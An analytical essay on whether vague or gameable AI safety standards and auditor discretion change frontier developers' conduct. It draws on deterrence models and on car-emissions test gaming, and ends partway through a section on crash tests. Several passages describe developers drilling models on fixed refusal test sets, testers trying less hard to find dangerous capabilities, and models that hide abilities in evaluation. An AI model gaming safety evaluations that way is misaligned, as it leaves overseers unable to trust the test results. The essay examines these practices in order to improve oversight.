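# Do vague or gameable AI safety standards still change what developers do, and what difference does auditor discretion make?

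## The objection, the reply and the terms they use

An AI safety standard is a requirement about how a company builds, tests, guards or releases its AI models. Governments and industry bodies write some of these standards. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have written several for themselves. Critics think any standard people could write today would be too vague to bind a developer or too easy to satisfy on paper. Defenders concede much of this but argue that even a poor standard changes what companies spend, build and disclose.

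Under the kind of requirement both sides have in mind, a developer must apply "adequate" safeguards before releasing a model that can give serious help with making a biological weapon. This requirement can fail because nobody agrees on what "adequate" means. The developer may think a filter on its chatbot is enough while an outside biologist disagrees, and no fact about the filter settles their disagreement. The requirement can also fail when everyone agrees on a test. If the model must refuse 99 percent of the dangerous questions on a fixed list of 500, the developer can train it on those questions until it passes, and a user who words the request differently can still get the help.

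### Vague and gameable

A standard can be vague or gameable without being both, though critics often treat the two faults as one and use words like "squishy" and "gameable" together. The writers of a *rule* fix its content before anyone acts, as with a numerical limit. A *vague standard*, such as one requiring "reasonable" or "adequate" safeguards, leaves its content open until someone judges a case. A *bright line* is a precise threshold between compliance and violation. A *gameable standard* is one that a company can meet on paper, or in the test, without providing the safety its writers wanted.

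The 99 percent requirement is precise but very easy to game. Suppose the standard instead required that a determined amateur be unable to get useful help from the model, and an outside team spent a month trying to get that help by any means it chose. "Determined" and "useful" are both vague, but the developer could not rehearse for attacks it had not seen, so almost the only dependable way to prepare would be to make the model hard to break.

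Making a vague standard more precise can make it easier to game. Holden Karnofsky's September 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious person so well that the person would have "a substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests replacing the loose phrases with more specific ones, such as a chance above 10 percent for someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. Nobody can measure that chance directly, because that would require novices to build and release a real weapon. Instead, some researchers give people laboratory tasks with a harmless organism in place of the dangerous one, but more often they just ask the model chemistry and biology questions.

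A poor score on the questions is decent evidence that the model could not stand in for an expert, if the testers tried hard to get a good score. A developer that prefers not to find the ability has a reason to try less hard. Karnofsky notes that a model that looks harmless in testing may show the ability once someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools. The 10 percent figure is precise, but the test used in practice is several steps removed from it, and each step leaves room for gaming.

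### Frameworks, thresholds and auditors

Much of the argument concerns *safety frameworks*, which are developers' published policies on which AI capabilities they treat as dangerous and what safeguards they will then apply. A *capability threshold* is the level of a dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Safety frameworks took shape in September 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, set out what a "responsible scaling policy" should contain in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. Anthropic released its own policy under that name the same month. METR's later survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that developers commonly commit to test whether a model is nearing a threshold, to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and to limit misuse.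 They also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards fall short.

An *auditor* is a person or body outside a firm's management that checks the firm against a standard, and the check is an *audit*. An official who does this is called an inspector or examiner. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, distinguishes compliance audits, which compare a firm with well-defined practices, from evaluations, which include tests for dangerous capabilities. It considers compliance audits inappropriate for now in many areas of AI because the standards are still emerging.

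That leaves the auditor much to decide. *Auditor discretion* is an auditor's freedom to choose what to examine, what evidence is enough, which faults matter and what verdict to give. An auditor with wide discretion can decide what "adequate" means in a particular case, and can check whether a model that passed a test is any safer. The same freedom lets a timid or friendly auditor approve a bad filter. *Client-paid auditing*, in which the firm being audited chooses and pays the auditor, makes that more tempting.

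### The objection

A month after METR's proposal, Siméon Campos (2023) gave an early and thorough statement of the objection in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, which compared the new policies with the methods of older dangerous industries. Campos, who had spent about ten months in the European and international bodies that write AI standards, mainly objected to undefined words. Anthropic's policy called it "unlikely" that a model at its third safety level could survive on its own in the real world, and Campos asked whether that meant one in ten, one in a hundred or one in a thousand. Without a number, outsiders cannot tell, if the event happens, whether the company managed the risk badly or had bad luck. US nuclear regulators, by contrast, require reactor designs to meet a theoretical core damage frequency of one in 10,000 years.

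Vague words can do harm without any bad faith. People who have spent a year building a model, and whose rivals are about to release theirs, will tend to read "adequate" generously. Karnofsky, who moved to Anthropic in 2025 and helped loosen its policy, grants in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that vaguer policies leave more room for such motivated reasoning. Campos found the widest opening in a clause that METR had suggested. Under it, a developer could carry on despite the danger if it judged that rivals posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other remedies, provided that it told its employees, its board and the authorities. Campos thought this killed the commitment, since no company regards itself as the bad one. (Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version.)

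The wording has not become much more precise since. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management; Campos is a co-author. Scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and none reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The difficulty of the subject explains only part of the low scores, since a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent.

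A separate objection is that developers can game the standards, and AI is unusually exposed to this. Developers improve models by training them against whatever they can score, so a safety test with known contents easily becomes another training target, and scores can rise faster than safety does. Campos's version of this objection is that the policies track symptoms of risk, meaning the particular abilities a test happens to probe, and never show that a model below the threshold is safe. One threshold METR proposed was whether a model could bring "the majority of people with any life sciences degree" up to specialist level in bioweapons work. Campos asked why the threshold was a majority, and whether 10 percent of those people would have been acceptable.

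The most serious objection is that a weak standard is worse than none. Miranda Bogen, in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, warns of "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence", which let people point to an audit or a test while no one examines the real risk. Campos feared the same thing in legislatures. Policymakers would struggle to judge the details that separate an ambitious policy from a feeble one. Companies would push the feeble one, and governments would adopt it because it appeared to involve no trade-off between safety and progress. Campos proposed renaming the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and opening each with a statement that it was no basis for public policy. METR edited its own page the following day, after feedback from readers, and now states there that it does not intend the policies "as a substitute for regulation, now or in the future".

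### The reply

Karnofsky (2023), in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, had already described squishy and gameable standards as a common complaint, and accepted most of it. Karnofsky imagines a voluntary standard with obvious holes. A developer can pick a soft auditor or violate the spirit of the rules, and if it abandons the standard, it only has to disclose that it has done so. Karnofsky still expects such a standard to make it more painful to release a model that nobody can show to be safe, through bad publicity, unhappy employees and the chance of later regulation. In the hopeful scenario, governments eventually take over the standard and make up for its loose wording by giving authorised auditors "a lot of discretion to declare AI systems unsafe".

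Part of this reply is that uncertainty itself deters. A company that knows exactly what a standard requires can do only that much, whereas one that cannot predict how a court or an auditor will read "adequate" may take extra precautions in case the reading is strict. The reply also holds that gaming costs money and rarely succeeds completely. The developer that drills its model on 500 questions ends up with a model that refuses those questions and probably many like them. It also has to keep its staff quiet about the method, and Karnofsky counts on the risk of whistleblowing to keep a company's internal tests fairly honest.

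Standards can also create pressure inside the firm. A developer that has announced what safeguards it will need, and estimated when it will reach the threshold, can plan its budgets and hiring accordingly. Karnofsky's September essay quotes Anthropic's statement that its security and other safety teams "have had to greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for its third safety level. That is the company's own account, and a firm growing so quickly would have hired many of those people anyway. Paul Christiano, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, likewise credited even preliminary policies with creating urgency around key protections, though he too denied that they could replace regulation.

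This pressure depends on people being able to see a failure, so vagueness weakens the defenders' case most here. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), says precise safety levels were meant to bind the company to keep its word even at great expense, or at least to admit that it had not. A company whose target is "adequate" security may miss it without having to admit anything.

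Karnofsky (2024) gives his fullest answer to the vagueness objection in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, arguing that companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them, as they do with their products. Nuclear regulators study a limited set of accidents, and drug regulators measure effects they have defined beforehand, but nobody has case studies or accident statistics for AI systems that do not yet exist. Mature methods could take decades, so the realistic alternative to a vague commitment is no commitment. On this view, critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it settles the open questions it has listed. Mueller (2026) similarly defends private AI standards as a "second-best" where ideal governance is out of reach, while conceding that they do not bind.

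Campos replied to the point about missing data that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had few accidents to count, and that they learned to estimate risk by making estimates, using expert judgement where they lacked statistics. Both writers want companies to begin before the science is ready. Campos wants them to start with a rough number for the acceptable risk, which has the advantage that outsiders can notice when it changes, while Karnofsky wants them to start with a rough promise about safeguards.

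Campos and Karnofsky also disagree about whether safety commitments improve over time. Campos asked for one example, from any industry, of a standard that became much more ambitious within five years; aviation had needed decades and a series of crashes. Karnofsky acknowledged at the end of 2024 that there had been few public revisions. There have been more since, and Anthropic had reached version 3.3 of its policy by May 2026. But Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification, so the number of revisions is a poor measure of progress. Karnofsky also has a large stake in the matter, and discloses in the essay being married to Anthropic's president and, through that marriage, having financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

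### What would settle it

The dispute is about the *force* of a standard, meaning the difference between what firms do under it and what they would have done without it. Force is different from compliance. Suppose one developer installs every safeguard on the list, but would have installed them all anyway because its customers insisted. It complies fully, yet the standard has no force. If another developer games the test and builds a third of what the writers wanted, but would otherwise have built nothing, the standard has changed its conduct despite poor compliance. Low marks for the text of a framework therefore don't prove that a standard lacks force, and Stelling and colleagues themselves caution that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice.

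"Without it" is also ambiguous. Defenders usually compare a weak standard with no standard, while people who fear displacement compare it with the better standard that might have come instead. A standard could do well on the first comparison and badly on the second. One commenter under Campos's post thought this was the real disagreement and took the opposite view, that weak rules now make better ones easier to pass because the question will keep coming up as AI's economic importance grows. Campos expected that there would be too little time for that.

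Even a standard with real force may achieve little if it takes effect slowly. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* reproduces a comment by the researcher Carl Shulman, who pointed out that the effective computing power behind AI was growing fourfold or more each year. At that rate, a developer that ignores the standard can produce the same danger within two years, even with a sixteenth of the resources of those that obey it. Regulation that would cripple an ordinary industry therefore delays the danger by months or a couple of years. Shulman thought the delay would be worthwhile if researchers used it to make advanced systems safe.

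Measuring a standard's force requires comparing the firms it covers with similar firms it doesn't cover, or with the same firms before it applied. Frontier developers are hard to compare this way because only about a dozen have frameworks, they watch and copy one another, and they adopted their policies while the technology, funding and public attention were all changing. Product safety, banking and financial auditing have longer records and many more firms, and some of their standards applied to one group of firms but not to a similar group.

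## How a vague standard changes a firm's choice

Uncertainty about what a standard requires can make companies more careful, as defenders of loosely worded AI standards claim, or let them do very little, as critics expect. Two papers from the 1980s give the conditions for each outcome. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, sets out the mathematics, and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) adds simulations.

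One of their examples is a railway whose engines may throw sparks into neighbouring fields. The railway can fit better spark arresters or run fewer trains, but it will learn what counted as "reasonable" care only when a court rules. Until then it has a rough idea of how much care the court might require, so it picks the level that minimises the cost of care plus the expected penalty.

### A worked example

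Suppose each unit of care costs a developer 1, and falling short of the standard brings an expected penalty of 8, such as a fine of 16 with a 50% chance of detection. If everyone knows that the standard requires 5 units, the developer spends 5, because spending less would bring the expected penalty and spending more would gain it nothing.

If the standard is instead vague, suppose the line is equally likely to fall anywhere from 3 to 7. A developer that spends an amount x within that range falls short with probability (7 − x)/4. Its expected total cost is x + 8(7 − x)/4, which simplifies to 14 − x. This total falls as x rises, so the developer spends 7, which is enough to meet even the strictest reading and less than the 8 that doing nothing would cost. Vagueness has raised spending by two-fifths, from 5 to 7, although the average line is still 5.

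If the line may fall anywhere from 0 to 10, a developer that spends x on care falls short with probability (10 − x)/10. With a penalty of 8, its expected total cost is 8 + 0.2x. Each unit of care adds to that total, so the developer spends nothing and risks the penalty. If the penalty rises to 12, the total becomes 12 − 0.2x, and the developer spends 10, twice what it spent under the clear line.

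The difference comes from how much an extra unit of care lowers the chance of falling short. If the line could fall anywhere within a range of four units, each unit of care lowers that chance by 25 percentage points, which is worth 2 to a developer facing a penalty of 8. If the range is ten units, each unit of care lowers the chance by only 10 points, which is worth 0.8, less than the unit costs. Mild vagueness can therefore strengthen a standard, but a very vague standard with a small penalty can have no effect.

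The developer also pays more under a vague standard. It pays 7 or 8 in the vague versions with the original penalty, compared with 5 under the clear line. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) reports a similar result for business firms whenever larger departures from the law are more likely to draw enforcement. A vague standard may therefore be working even when a company complains about it.

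### A more realistic spread

In the example, spending jumps between everything and nothing because every line in the range is equally likely. Craswell and Calfee mostly used a bell curve, in which readings near the average are the most common, and the firm's choice then changes gradually. *Probabilistic Compliance* (Raskolnikov, 2017) reprints one of their simulations and adds the chance that the firm turns out to have complied. The firm chooses how much of a harmful activity to do, such as how fast to drive, so a lower number means more care. The best level for society and the average line are both 500.

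| Spread of possible lines (standard deviation) | Level the firm chooses | Chance that it has complied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 497 | 100% |
| 50 | 425 | 93% |
| 100 | 407 | 82% |
| 200 | 429 | 64% |
| 400 | 500 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 626 | 45% |

The firm is most careful at a spread of 100. Beyond that it becomes less careful, and past 400 it does more harm than it would under a perfectly clear standard. Raskolnikov doubts that the widest spreads describe real laws, because under them a firm making no effort would have a fair chance of passing and a perfect one would have a fair chance of failing. That doubt is reasonable for tax law, which has courts, precedents and specialist lawyers, but less convincing for a word like "adequate" in a new AI standard that nobody has yet applied.

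In a laboratory experiment, Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016, *Behavior Under Vague Standards*) varied how unpredictable a threshold was and found the same general pattern. Low variability made participants too cautious, and higher variability made them too lax. Even very slight variability made some individuals behave erratically. The result supports defenders of vague standards only where a standard is slightly vague, and laboratory participants are very different from a company with lawyers.

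Raskolnikov uses the right-hand column of the table to criticise officials who keep the law unclear to frighten firms, as the US tax authority has done by withholding guidance. As the law becomes clearer, a firm's position becomes more likely to be lawful. That likelihood is a sensible measure in tax, where nobody knows what conduct would be best for society, but a poor measure of how strongly a standard affects what firms do. The firm at 407 takes more care than the firm at 497, even though a court is more likely to rule against the firm at 407.

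### The penalty and the firm

The extra caution depends on liability jumping when a firm falls below the standard. Calfee and Craswell compare a firm that must then pay for all the harm from its activity with one that pays only for the harm its shortfall added. The second firm pays almost nothing for a slight violation, so it has no reason to keep a safety margin, and vagueness can only reduce its care.

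If the penalty in the example were 1.5 for every missing unit instead of a flat 8, the developer would still spend 5 when the line is clear. It would spend about 4.3 when the line may fall from 3 to 7, and about 3.3 when it may fall from 0 to 10. A graded penalty thus removes both the extra spending caused by mild vagueness and the collapse in spending caused by severe vagueness.

Legal scholars disagree about whether courts make a careless party pay for all the harm that follows or only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. *Legal Error* (Schwartz, 1998) recounts an example from a critic named Kahan about a fence around a cricket ground. The best height is ten feet, but the court wrongly demands eleven. If the owner is liable only for balls that an eleven-foot fence would have stopped, paying for those few balls is cheaper than building higher, so the fence stays at ten feet.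 The argument works for cricket balls because anyone can see how high they flew. It is much harder to tell which injuries a speeding driver would have avoided by slowing down, and Schwartz thinks courts often ignore the question and charge the driver for all of them. Harm from an AI model would usually raise the same difficulty. If someone planned an attack with a chatbot's help, it would be hard to show whether a better filter would have stopped that person.

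The developer must also be able to adjust its care in small amounts. Suppose it can buy only a complete package of safeguards for 5, and the line may fall anywhere from 3 to 7. The package has an even chance of being enough, so buying it costs 5 plus an expected 4 in penalties, or 9. Doing nothing costs 8 in penalties, so the developer is better off buying no safeguards. Schwartz describes a group of models built on such yes-or-no choices, in which legal mistakes in either direction reduce compliance. These models may fit a decision about whether to hold back a release better than a decision about how many safety staff to hire.

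Firms also differ in their costs. Under the clear line, a developer that can buy care at half the usual price buys 5 units, as its rival does. If the line could be anywhere from 0 to 10 and the penalty is 8, the lower-cost developer buys 10 units while the rival buys none. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2026), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, argue that this separation can be useful, because a known standard leads very different firms to take the same amount of care. In their analysis, uncertainty improves incentives for firms with unusually high or low costs and worsens them for those in the middle, and society as a whole may gain. That possible gain is less reassuring when one careless developer could cause the harm alone.

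### What an auditor changes

When auditors interpret a standard inconsistently, the range of spending they might require widens. If it widens from 3–7 to 2.5–7.5, the developer spends 7.5 to satisfy the strictest auditor, because that is still cheaper than the penalty. If it widens to 1–9, satisfying the strictest auditor would cost 9, which is more than the penalty, so the developer spends nothing. Inspectors often disagree about the same facts, so this matters in practice.

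With more lenient auditors, who draw the line between 1 and 5, the developer spends 5 instead of 7. Stricter auditors raise spending only if the penalty is large enough. If they draw the line between 5 and 9, the developer spends nothing, because satisfying the strictest of them would cost more than the penalty of 8. Calfee and Craswell found that shifting a standard generally moves conduct in the same direction, but by less than the shift. They also identified conditions under which tightening a standard slightly makes conduct worse.

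An auditor can also be lenient by passing some developers regardless of what they have done. If it passes half of those that should fail, the expected penalty falls from 8 to 4, and the developer facing a line between 3 and 7 stops spending, even though the written standard and the fine are unchanged.

The developer acts on the range it perceives, which may differ from the range auditors would apply. Raskolnikov describes how lawyers advising on a vague tax provision tend to settle on a shared reading even when officials have said nothing. Their clients also press them to approve cheaper and cheaper positions, and no client presses for more expensive ones. If the same process leads a developer to believe the line lies between 2 and 4 when it actually lies between 3 and 7, its spending falls from 7 to 4. Karnofsky raises a similar concern about motivated reasoning inside AI companies. A regulator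 can stop this process by clarifying the law or, as Raskolnikov suggests, by announcing that the question is still open.

### When to fix the content in advance

Legislators can choose how much of this uncertainty to create. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between a rule and a vague standard as one of timing and cost. The law's level of detail is a separate choice, since a rule can be a single number or run to a hundred pages.

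Writing a rule takes research at the start. A standard postpones that work, so every firm has to guess what the standard requires and every auditor or court has to work it out. Which is cheaper therefore depends heavily on the number of similar cases. If fixing the content in advance costs 100, and leaving it open costs an extra 4 in each case, the rule is cheaper from the 26th case onwards. If technical change makes the rule obsolete after ten cases, it costs more than it saves.

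Rules also tell people what to do, an advantage that the deterrence model leaves out. Craswell and Calfee assume that a firm knows how to take care and only has to decide how much to take. In *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance* (2018), participants editing a text did better with specific instructions than with a vague standard because they needed the guidance. A small developer with no biologists is in a similar position when asked for "reasonable" protection against bioweapons. But a rule that sets a fixed number will catch some harmless conduct and miss some dangerous conduct.

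Even when everything a rule measures can be counted, finding the right number can take years. In 2004 the US Congress imposed a punitive tax regime on companies that moved their legal home abroad, unless they had "substantial business activities" in the new country. By Raskolnikov's count, officials made three attempts over ten years to define that phrase. They first tried a test with several factors, some examples and a guaranteed safe zone. They then removed the examples and the safe zone, and later replaced the test with a requirement that 25 percent of the group's employees, pay, assets and income be in the new country.

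Frontier AI has few firms, few decided cases and fast technical change, which all favour leaving the content of safety standards open for now. But legislatures can already make some requirements specific, such as a deadline in hours or days for reporting a serious incident, which needs no new science.

### Principles first, with close oversight

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, reach a similar conclusion for AI regulation. They recommend that policymakers start with broad principles, such as that frontier systems "should be safe and secure", and turn them into specific rules as knowledge improves. A few requirements could be rules from the start, and the right level of detail may differ between areas such as protecting model weights and monitoring misuse. One specific rule they give as an example would require developers to train models with human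 feedback. Such a rule is easy to enforce, but it would tie developers to one method even after someone found a better one, and it encourages box-ticking.

The proposal also says that regulators and third parties must closely oversee how developers apply the principles, and that governments must urgently build the capacity for this oversight. A legislature could easily leave out these two parts. Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions behind their advice and accept that someone who disputes them may prefer more rules.

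They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and that many safety practices are still new. Both hold in 2026, judging by how often Anthropic has revised its policy and how poorly developers' frameworks scored in Stelling and colleagues' assessment.

They also assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Developers still have the earliest access to their own unreleased models, which is a large advantage in safety research. The second assumption looks, if anything, better supported than in 2024, since companies have weakened some commitments without clear justification. Together, the two assumptions explain the preference for letting developers choose their methods while somebody else watches how they use that freedom.

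The assumption that regulators have limited expertise and access is weaker than it was. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and other countries created similar bodies, so some governments now have specialists who can test frontier models. But these specialists do not always work for the body that enforces the law, and a good test result does not replace access to a company's internal decisions.

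Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is the least secure of the seven assumptions. Recognising a bad safety plan is often easier than specifying a good one, but it still takes knowledge and access, which they say regulators lack. Auditors without that knowledge and access would give inconsistent verdicts, which would widen the range of outcomes a developer could expect. The proposal relies on governments building capacity before developers learn that nobody can tell good compliance from bad.

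The last assumption is that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. The largest ones can afford lawyers and a margin of safety, but a developer can also respond to uncertainty by spending nothing and waiting, as in the worked example. In that example's terms, a legislature that enacts the principles but postpones the oversight may leave the line somewhere between 0 and 10 and the penalty well below 8.

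### A penalty that someone imposes

All these results assume that somebody will impose the penalty. If the chance of that is close to zero, the developer spends nothing on meeting the standard, whether it is clear or vague. The size of the fine matters too, and the capped fines in US state AI laws are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

The penalty for breaking a voluntary standard is mostly bad publicity, unhappy staff and lost customers. Craswell and Calfee let the penalty and the vagueness vary independently, but here vagueness both widens the range and shrinks the penalty, because a vague target makes a failure harder to see. The defenders' argument from uncertainty is therefore much stronger for a law with an authorised auditor than for a company's own promise.

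A penalty also deters less if the firm can't pay it in full. Suppose the developer is worth only 6, so a penalty of 8 can take only 6 from it. It will still spend 5 to meet a clear standard. But if the standard could fall anywhere from 3 to 7, being sure of meeting it costs 7, and the developer is better off spending nothing and risking bankruptcy. So as a firm's worth falls, a vague standard stops influencing it before a clear one does. Much the same reasoning applies to a developer that expects to fail unless it releases its model before a rival does. A catastrophe could also cause more damage than any company could pay for.

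The basic model assumes that firms are indifferent to risk, and dropping that assumption strengthens the defenders' case. Calfee and Craswell show that a firm that dislikes risk leans further towards caution when it faces liability for all the harm, and managers who could lose their jobs over a scandal may well dislike risk. But the model also measures care on a single scale, which assumes that all the care an auditor counts improves safety. A developer may find it cheaper to take measures that impress the auditor than measures that make its AI model harder to misuse.

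## How much real safety survives when firms game the test

Suppose a product needs 10 points on a safety test before the firm may sell it, and each point of real improvement costs 3. A point of cosmetic improvement, which raises the score without making the product safer, costs 1, but the firm can find only 6 such points. It will take all 6 and then make 4 points of real improvement, at a total cost of 18 instead of the 30 it would have spent complying honestly. The firm has gamed the standard, but its product is still 4 points safer than it would have been with no standard.

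If the firm never runs out of cosmetic improvements, it can buy 10 points' worth at a cost of 10 without making the product any safer. As long as cosmetic points cost less than real ones, their exact price doesn't affect safety, but the number available affects it a great deal.

A regulator who knows that firms can fake 6 points could raise the pass mark to 16 and get 10 points of real improvement. But this is hard on an honest rival, which would have to earn all 16 points, and it achieves nothing if firms can fake any number of points.

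Closing the loophole can backfire if the penalty is small. If the fine for failing is 20, the firm prefers to spend 18 and pass. If cosmetic improvements no longer count, passing costs 30, so the firm pays the fine and improves nothing. To prevent this, the regulator would have to raise the fine above 30 or lower the pass mark. With a pass mark of 6 on a test that can't be gamed, the firm again spends 18, and all 6 points come from real improvements.

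### When a test draws effort away

In that example the worst outcome is wasted money. A test can also make a product less safe, if the firm improves its score by neglecting something the test leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out the theory of this "multitask" problem. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Exams can measure basic skills, but curiosity and creative thinking are much harder to score, so a teacher paid by results has a reason to spend less time on them. (One teacher in South Carolina went further in 1989 and gave pupils the answers.)

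When the exam measures basic skills accurately, the best reward for one more unit of them is

reward = B₁ − B₂ × d

where B₁ is the value of that unit, B₂ is the value of a unit of the unmeasured skills, and d is how much teaching of the unmeasured skills the extra drill displaces. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 12 and d is one half, the reward should be 4. If B₂ is 20, the reward should be zero, however good the exam is. But d can also be negative, because some activities make others easier. An AI developer that builds a system for logging conversations, in order to pass a test on spotting misuse, may find that the logs help it to investigate attacks that nobody tested for. Rewarding the measured activity then does more good than it appears to.

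In Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest result, a building contractor will willingly work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee, dividing them between careful work and finishing on time as the homeowner prefers. If the homeowner adds any bonus for finishing on time, the contractor puts all the hours into speed. A job done without care is worthless in the model, so the best bonus is zero. Few real cases are so extreme, but a safety standard could go wrong in the same way. A developer may employ researchers to look for any way its model could do harm. If a regulator then scores the developer only on bioweapons questions, the developer may move most of the researchers to those questions, and the standard could reduce overall safety even while the score improves.

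One remedy in the paper is to give the measurable tasks to one person, with strong rewards for performance, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another on fixed pay. Similarly, a developer could protect the budget of the staff who look for unknown dangers, regardless of how the developer scores on tests.

### Cleaner in the laboratory than on the road

Researchers can measure how much real improvement survived gaming of the European Union's carbon dioxide limits for new cars, because they have separate data on what the cars emitted in ordinary driving. The EU announced the limits in 2007 and phased them in between 2012 and 2015. Each maker's new cars had to average 130 grams per kilometre, adjusted for weight, with the aim of cutting emissions by 18 percent. A maker that stayed at the 2007 average of 146 grams would have owed about €1,280 per car. By 2014 every maker had met the full target.

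Compliance depended on a laboratory test in which a driver took the car through a set series of speeds on a treadmill. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, report that carmakers prepared for the test by taping over the car's seams, removing its side mirrors and over-inflating its tyres. Carmakers could also tune the engine to the exact speeds in the test. The rules did not expressly forbid them to submit a modified car.

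Reynaert and Sallee measured on-road fuel use with records from a Dutch fuel-card company, which logged the litres bought and the odometer reading at each fill-up. After discarding unreliable entries, they had 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers. Cars released around 1998 used about 12 percent more fuel than their official rating, and cars released in 2014 used almost 55 percent more. About 65 percent of the official gains since the policy began were false.

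Most of these people drove company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven wastefully. That would widen the gap in every year, so it would not explain why the gap grew so fast after 2007. The gap still grew when the researchers compared versions of the same model and accounted for season, fuel type and distance driven.

Reynaert (2021), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, found no sign that makers lowered their average emissions by selling smaller cars, which would also have been an honest reduction. The average new car was slightly heavier and more powerful in 2011 than in 2007. Reynaert then estimated how fast emissions were falling for cars of a given size, weight and power, using first the official ratings and then the Dutch road data. After the announcement, the yearly fall sped up by about 2.4 percentage points in the official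 ratings but by only 0.7 points on the road, so about 30 percent of the extra improvement was real and 70 percent was gaming. "Gaming" here means any improvement that did not reach the road, so it may include some honest technology that happens to work best at the speeds in the test.

Neither study could compare the makers with similar firms that escaped the limits. A recession began soon after the announcement, and several countries started to tax cars by their official emissions. Reynaert used a model of the car market to estimate the effect of the limits alone, and put it at a 5 percent cut in actual emissions. The benefits of the limits exceeded the losses to buyers and makers only when Reynaert counted side effects such as less congestion and the fuel savings that buyers had undervalued. Stricter enforcement would have cost buyers and makers more, but the larger cut in emissions would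 have justified the extra cost.

Car buyers had little reason to demand that enforcement. In simulations, Reynaert and Sallee found that buyers gained from gaming on balance, even when it fooled them, because cheaper compliance kept prices down. Everyone affected by the extra emissions bore the loss. Customers may have equally little reason to demand enforcement of an AI safety standard that mainly protects other people, such as a test of whether a model can help with bioweapons. Competition did not restrain gaming either. In the same simulations, the emission limits roughly tripled what a single firm gained by gaming while its rivals stayed honest, and the actual gap between test and on-road results widened at every large maker.

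Volkswagen's gaming of the test amounted to fraud. In 2015 the company admitted fitting diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that recognised the official test and fully ran the controls on nitrogen oxides only during the test. It later pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States. Such software can improve test results almost without limit while leaving the cars no cleaner, so only the fear of being caught holds a firm back. Reynaert infers from carmakers' conduct that they expected lawsuits and lost reputation to cost less than cleaner engines. The scandal led to dozens of lawsuits, and other carmakers have since faced claims too.

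In 2017 the EU replaced the treadmill test with one closer to real driving, and according to the European Commission, new cars must also carry devices that record their fuel consumption. In Commission data reported in CarExpert's *The green tech thats more than three times dirtier*, petrol cars were 23.7 percent above their official values, about half the gap under the old test. But the gap soon began to grow again. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared official values with German drivers' fuel records and found a gap of 8 percent in 2018 and 14 percent in 2022, according to Clean Energy Wire (2024). Over a longer period, ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2024) found that official emissions had fallen more than three times as much as real ones.

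Plug-in hybrids come closest to the case in which firms can keep improving their test results without making real improvements. The cars' official emissions values assume that owners charge them often, and many owners do not. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* analysed data from the cars' recording devices. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports that cars registered in 2024 averaged 145 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the road, against an official 24. This gap requires no tampering, because carmakers receive credit for electric driving that their customers don't do. Carmakers want the EU to cancel a correction planned for 2027.

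| Comparison | Official values | On the road | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly progress after 2007 | 2.4 points | 0.7 points | Reynaert |
| Combustion and hybrid cars, 2009 to 2022 | down 19.5% | down 5.8% | ICCT |
| Passenger cars, 2018 to 2022 | down 7.3% | down 2.3% | Clean Energy Wire |
| Plug-in hybrids, 2023 to 2024 | down about 15% | up about 5% | The Next Web |

In the top three rows, the improvement on the road is about 30 percent of the official improvement. The agreement among these rows is weaker evidence than it appears, because the periods overlap and the two middle rows both rely on German drivers' records. Those two rows also include progress that carmakers would have made without any limits.

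### Crash tests and the other front seat

A treadmill test can miss what happens on the road, but a car that protects a dummy in a laboratory crash has withstood an actual crash. Makers can still neglect whatever the crash test leaves out. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit funded by car insurers, introduced its "small overlap" test, in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour, much as if the car had clipped a tree. Nearly all cars did well in an older test that used 40 percent of the width. In the new one, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), only about 10 percent earned the top rating, "good", and 40 percent earned the lowest, "poor".

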